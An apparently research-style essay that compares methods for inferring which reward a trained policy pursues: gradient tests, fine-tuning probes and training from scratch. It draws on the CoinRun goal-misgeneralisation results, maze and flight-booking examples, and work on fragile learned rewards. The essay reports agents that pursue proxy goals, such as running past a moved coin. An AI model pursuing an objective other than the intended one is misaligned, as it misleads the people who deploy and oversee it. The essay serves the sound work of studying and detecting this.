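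*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and narrows it with successive rounds of evidence. An investigator can also use the distribution to identify prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. The paper tests the method on a language model trained to be less toxic. Sun and van der Schaar's review mainly covers another use of IRL, building reward models from human data.

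Joselowitz et al. and Beigi et al. use gradients only to fit the reward and to train new models on it, and neither computes the gradient of the trained policy's return. A search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that computes a trained language model's policy gradients under candidate rewards to identify its objective, but the search didn't cover blogs or forums.

The five models that Beigi and colleagues trained would suit a first experiment because their rewards, reference model and training settings are known. An investigator could put the five rewards on a common scale, compute each model's gradient under each reward with the original KL penalty, and check whether each model's own reward gives the smallest gradient. Repeating this with the wrong $\beta$, the wrong reference model, and earlier checkpoints of the models would show how much each change affects the result.

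## How do these methods compare with training from scratch under each reward?

GIRL and the fine-tuning probe both start from the finished policy and test whether it is locally optimal for a candidate reward $R$. An investigator could instead train new policies from random parameters on each candidate reward and see which reward produces a policy like the observed one. This tests whether $R$ tends to produce such a policy with a given algorithm and environment.

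Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how one could write the second question as a likelihood. Let $p(\tau|R)$ be the probability that a policy trained on $R$ produces the observed trajectory $\tau$, and let $\eta(R)$ be the plausibility of $R$ beforehand. Then

$$\eta(R|\tau)\propto p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R).$$

They add that this likelihood is intractable to compute in practice. Even a rough estimate would take many training runs for every reward.

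### When the answers differ

Suppose a robot must press the correct one of four buttons at each of ten steps, and earns a point only if every press is correct. A policy that always presses the right buttons is optimal, so further training on this reward leaves it unchanged. A new policy that presses at random has about a one in a million chance of earning the point in an episode, and about a 1% chance of earning it at least once in 10,000 episodes. Training from scratch will therefore almost always fail, and an investigator who relies on it may reject the right reward.

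Conversely, training on a reward can often produce a policy that isn't optimal for it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most levels the cheese was in the top left corner. A policy that always goes to the corner isn't optimal if any level has the cheese elsewhere, yet standard training kept producing policies that favoured the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Below that share, the mistake reduces the average return only slightly. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the levels have the cheese elsewhere, a policy that is perfect in all the others loses at most 0.01, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. An accurate gradient would usually be evidence against the cheese reward here, even though the policy was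 trained on it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of such a mismatch is CoinRun. In this video game, the player starts on the left and must avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching it ended the episode and earned 10 points, the only reward in the game.

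Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it pursued a different reward. This behaviour became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

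An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes on the way. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Later work suggests that the influence is weak at most. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, reports that the standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, plausibly only because it avoided hazards and didn't get stuck. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024)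 report signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

None of these researchers ran a fine-tuning probe on their agents, but we can work out mathematically what to expect. On the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" give their reward at practically the same moment, so they have the same gradient, and a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. Training from scratch on those levels can't separate them either, because two runs with the same random seed are identical if their rewards agree at every step.

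On levels with the coin away from the right end, "reach the coin" should produce a gradient, because the agent could get more reward by stopping for the coin. "Reach the right end" should leave the policy nearly unchanged, although neither gradient will be exactly zero because real agents sometimes hit a monster. The investigator also has to let the episode continue after the agent touches the coin. Otherwise an accidental touch would prevent the agent from reaching the end, and training on the right-end reward would teach it to avoid coins.

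The probe would therefore reject the reward that the developers used, which is correct if we want to know what the agent does when the coin moves, but wrong if we want to know how it was trained. Training from scratch helps with the second question. If ten new agents trained on the coin reward all run past moved coins, the observed agent is a normal product of that reward and those levels, and we don't need to suppose that the developers secretly used a different reward. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds.

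### Choosing the test levels

What the probe can show depends on the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, the right end) is also optimal for the true goal (the coin). Such levels never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. If a share $\alpha$ of the test levels has the coin elsewhere and the policy is optimal in the rest, the gradient for the coin reward is

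$$\nabla_\theta J=\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{moved}},$$

where $J_{\text{moved}}$ is the return on the levels with moved coins. At $\alpha=0.02$ the gradient is a fiftieth of what it would be if every coin had moved, and the KL divergence after one small step is 2,500 times smaller. An investigator who has these two candidates in mind should therefore test only on levels where they conflict.

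Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is trying to move right or to reach the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could pass through that wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept going. On such levels, a reward for being at the wall would push the policy to stop there, while a reward for moving right wouldn't.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns which flights Alice prefers from her past choices, using three features: cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Her true weights are $(-1,\,-5,\,-3)$, but the weights $(1,\,-5,\,2)$ explain her two recorded choices equally well. Under those weights, the assistant books expensive night flights. Offering Alice two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would expose the mistake, because the two sets of weights favour different flights.

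Finding such cases systematically would help. In the maze experiments, a program searched for levels on which the policy fell far short of the best possible return, and training on those levels usually corrected the policy's goal. An investigator could look for levels where the shortfall is large under one candidate reward and small under another. This requires estimating the best possible return, and the estimate can be wrong. In one of the three environments, good scores were so rare that the best return found so far was a misleading estimate, and one of the programs that relied on it did worse than ordinary training.

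In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) similarly compare a trained network with several known algorithms. They search for situations in which the algorithms choose differently, and fix this set before they look at the network so they can't tailor it to the result. Suppose every two algorithms differ by at least $\Delta$ on average over the set, the network is within $\epsilon$ of one of them, and each measured distance is off by at most $\zeta$. If $\Delta>2\epsilon+2\zeta$, the algorithm with the smallest measured distance is the right one. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.04$, the algorithms have to differ by more than 0.28. To compare rewards this way, an investigator would first need a good policy for each candidate reward, which may require training from scratch.

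### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

A reward can fit an existing policy and still be useless for training another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons. In this method, a policy produces short clips of behaviour, a labeller picks the better clip in each pair, and a network learns a reward from these choices. The policy then trains on that reward and produces more clips. McKinney and colleagues used a program with access to the true reward as the labeller. After this process, they froze the learned reward, trained new policies on it from scratch, and scored the original policies and the new ones by the true reward.

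In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of clips. They learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. More training between rounds made the original policies better but the new ones worse. With 8 million training steps in total, most clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered good and bad running more evenly. The researchers suggest that a reward learned mostly from good running gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out moving at random.

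The other main test was a 400-cell grid with two rooms, where the policy should stay in the inside room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With the average of five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

The failures on the grid came from the learned reward itself, which was sometimes very high in outside cells that the clips rarely showed. Slow learning can't explain them, because the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly. Suppose the learned reward is 10 per step inside the room and 12 in one outside cell. A policy that never leaves the room gets no gradient from that cell, but the best policy for this reward goes there and stays. Averaging several networks helps because they rarely make the same error in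 the same place.

A reward may pass the gradient test at the policy but fail when used to train from scratch because it is wrong in places the policy never visits. The policy then isn't globally optimal for the reward, and training from scratch has exposed a false pass. The reward may also fail because it is right but hard to learn from, in which case the policy may well be optimal. McKinney and colleagues didn't check whether the original policies were stationary under the final rewards, so their results don't show how often those rewards would have passed the gradient test. They also saw no such failures when they trained for longer in a smaller, one-room grid.

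In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found similar failures with rewards inferred from demonstrations, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. New policies trained on these rewards ended with negative returns in the simulated Ant task and stopped improving well below the expert's level in three others. The method they tested adjusts the reward and the policy together in small steps, so the final reward never had to train a policy from scratch. They got much better results by training the reward on the whole history of the policy's behaviour, averaging several reward networks, and occasionally restarting the policy from random parameters.

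Adding a shaping term then made learning faster still. Rewards that differ only by shaping look identical at the finished policy, but one may train a new policy much faster than another, as with CR-IRL.

Other results are mixed. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), a reward learned on a single task couldn't train a new agent on that task, and its correlation with the true reward was only 0.18. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on rewards repaired by a learned correction. These rewards mostly worked with new seeds and longer training, but in a glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair.

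*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, reports that new agents trained on one frozen reward reached their destination in 59% of episodes, compared with 4% for the policy that had learned alongside the reward. Another method explained the recorded routes best, but new agents trained on its reward reached their destination in 35% of episodes on average, with a spread of 24 percentage points between seeds.

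Training a successful policy from scratch on a reward doesn't prove that the reward is right either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a grid where an agent should earn 1 point for covering a goal block. The researchers tested the learned reward on artificial images and found that it gave a point whenever no goal block was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is standing on the block. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, but they would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goal blocks.

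### What each approach costs

| | Gradient method | Fine-tuning probe | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per candidate | One gradient, from shared recordings | Several short runs | Several full runs |
| Environment | Recordings are enough | Needed for training | Needed for training |
| Role of random seeds | None beyond sampling noise | Separate noise from a consistent pull | Show how often a reward leads to such a policy |
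| Original set-up | Discount factor, bonuses and penalties | The same, and suitable training settings | Algorithm, network, levels and length of training as well |

Each CoinRun training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one GPU. At that rate, training from scratch under ten candidate rewards, with five seeds each, would take 1,500 hours and 10 billion time steps. A probe with 1% as many steps per run would take about 15 hours in total, plus time for its controls.

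Five seeds may not be enough for training from scratch. If a reward leads to the observed kind of policy in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that none of five runs will produce it. With nine runs, the chance falls to 4%.

The greatest weakness of training from scratch is that it depends on details the investigator may not know. In the maze, the same cheese reward produced policies with different goals depending on whether the cheese was away from the corner in 1% or 10% of the levels. An investigator who guessed this share wrong could train on the true reward, get a different policy, and reject that reward. Tests run on the existing policy don't have to reproduce its training history, but they can also give wrong results if they use the wrong discount factor or leave out an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

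Little direct evidence compares further training with training from scratch. *BC-IRL* (2023) transferred a learned reward to new settings and either fine-tuned the old policy on it or trained a new one. Fine-tuning did slightly better with the hardest change in starting positions and about equally well otherwise. But the experiment aimed for good performance, so it doesn't show which approach identifies rewards more reliably.

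### Does the policy pursue a reward at all?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained policy need not have reward as its goal. A policy could be a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. If so, the question of which reward it pursues may have no correct answer.

The CoinRun agents lend this some support. Each also had a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. In levels with a passable wall, the critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the policy always went through it, so the policy wasn't maximising even the estimates used to train it.

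One can reply that a recovered reward only describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues call the objective that best describes what a system does its "revealed objective", and point out that it depends on the environment, so a system has no single revealed objective. Some reward will always fit the recordings, so a useful description has to be simpler than the recordings and predict what the policy will do in situations they don't cover.

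Langosco and colleagues offer a way to check whether a goal describes behaviour better than a simple rule. On a grid of 400 squares, they calculated how probable each path was if the agent was heading for some square, and how probable it was if the agent followed a fixed table that maps the type of square ahead to an action. If both explanations are equally probable beforehand, the goal explanation has a probability of over 99.9% for a path to the goal's old location, but 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The paths were scripted rather than produced by trained networks, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

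An investigator could use newly generated levels to test whether a CoinRun agent's reward is reaching the right end. If it is, further training on this reward should change the policy less than training on a random reward with the same spread, while training on the coin reward should change it more. A policy trained from scratch on the right-end reward should earn little more of that reward than the observed policy.

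A harder test is a level where the only way to the right end starts with a detour to the left. An agent that pursues the right end should take the detour, while one that follows the rule "run right and jump over obstacles" should hit a dead end. Failure would suggest that the agent follows the rule, but it might also fail because it never learned to turn back. Testing agents that had met detours during training, with the coin still at the right end, would give a clearer result.
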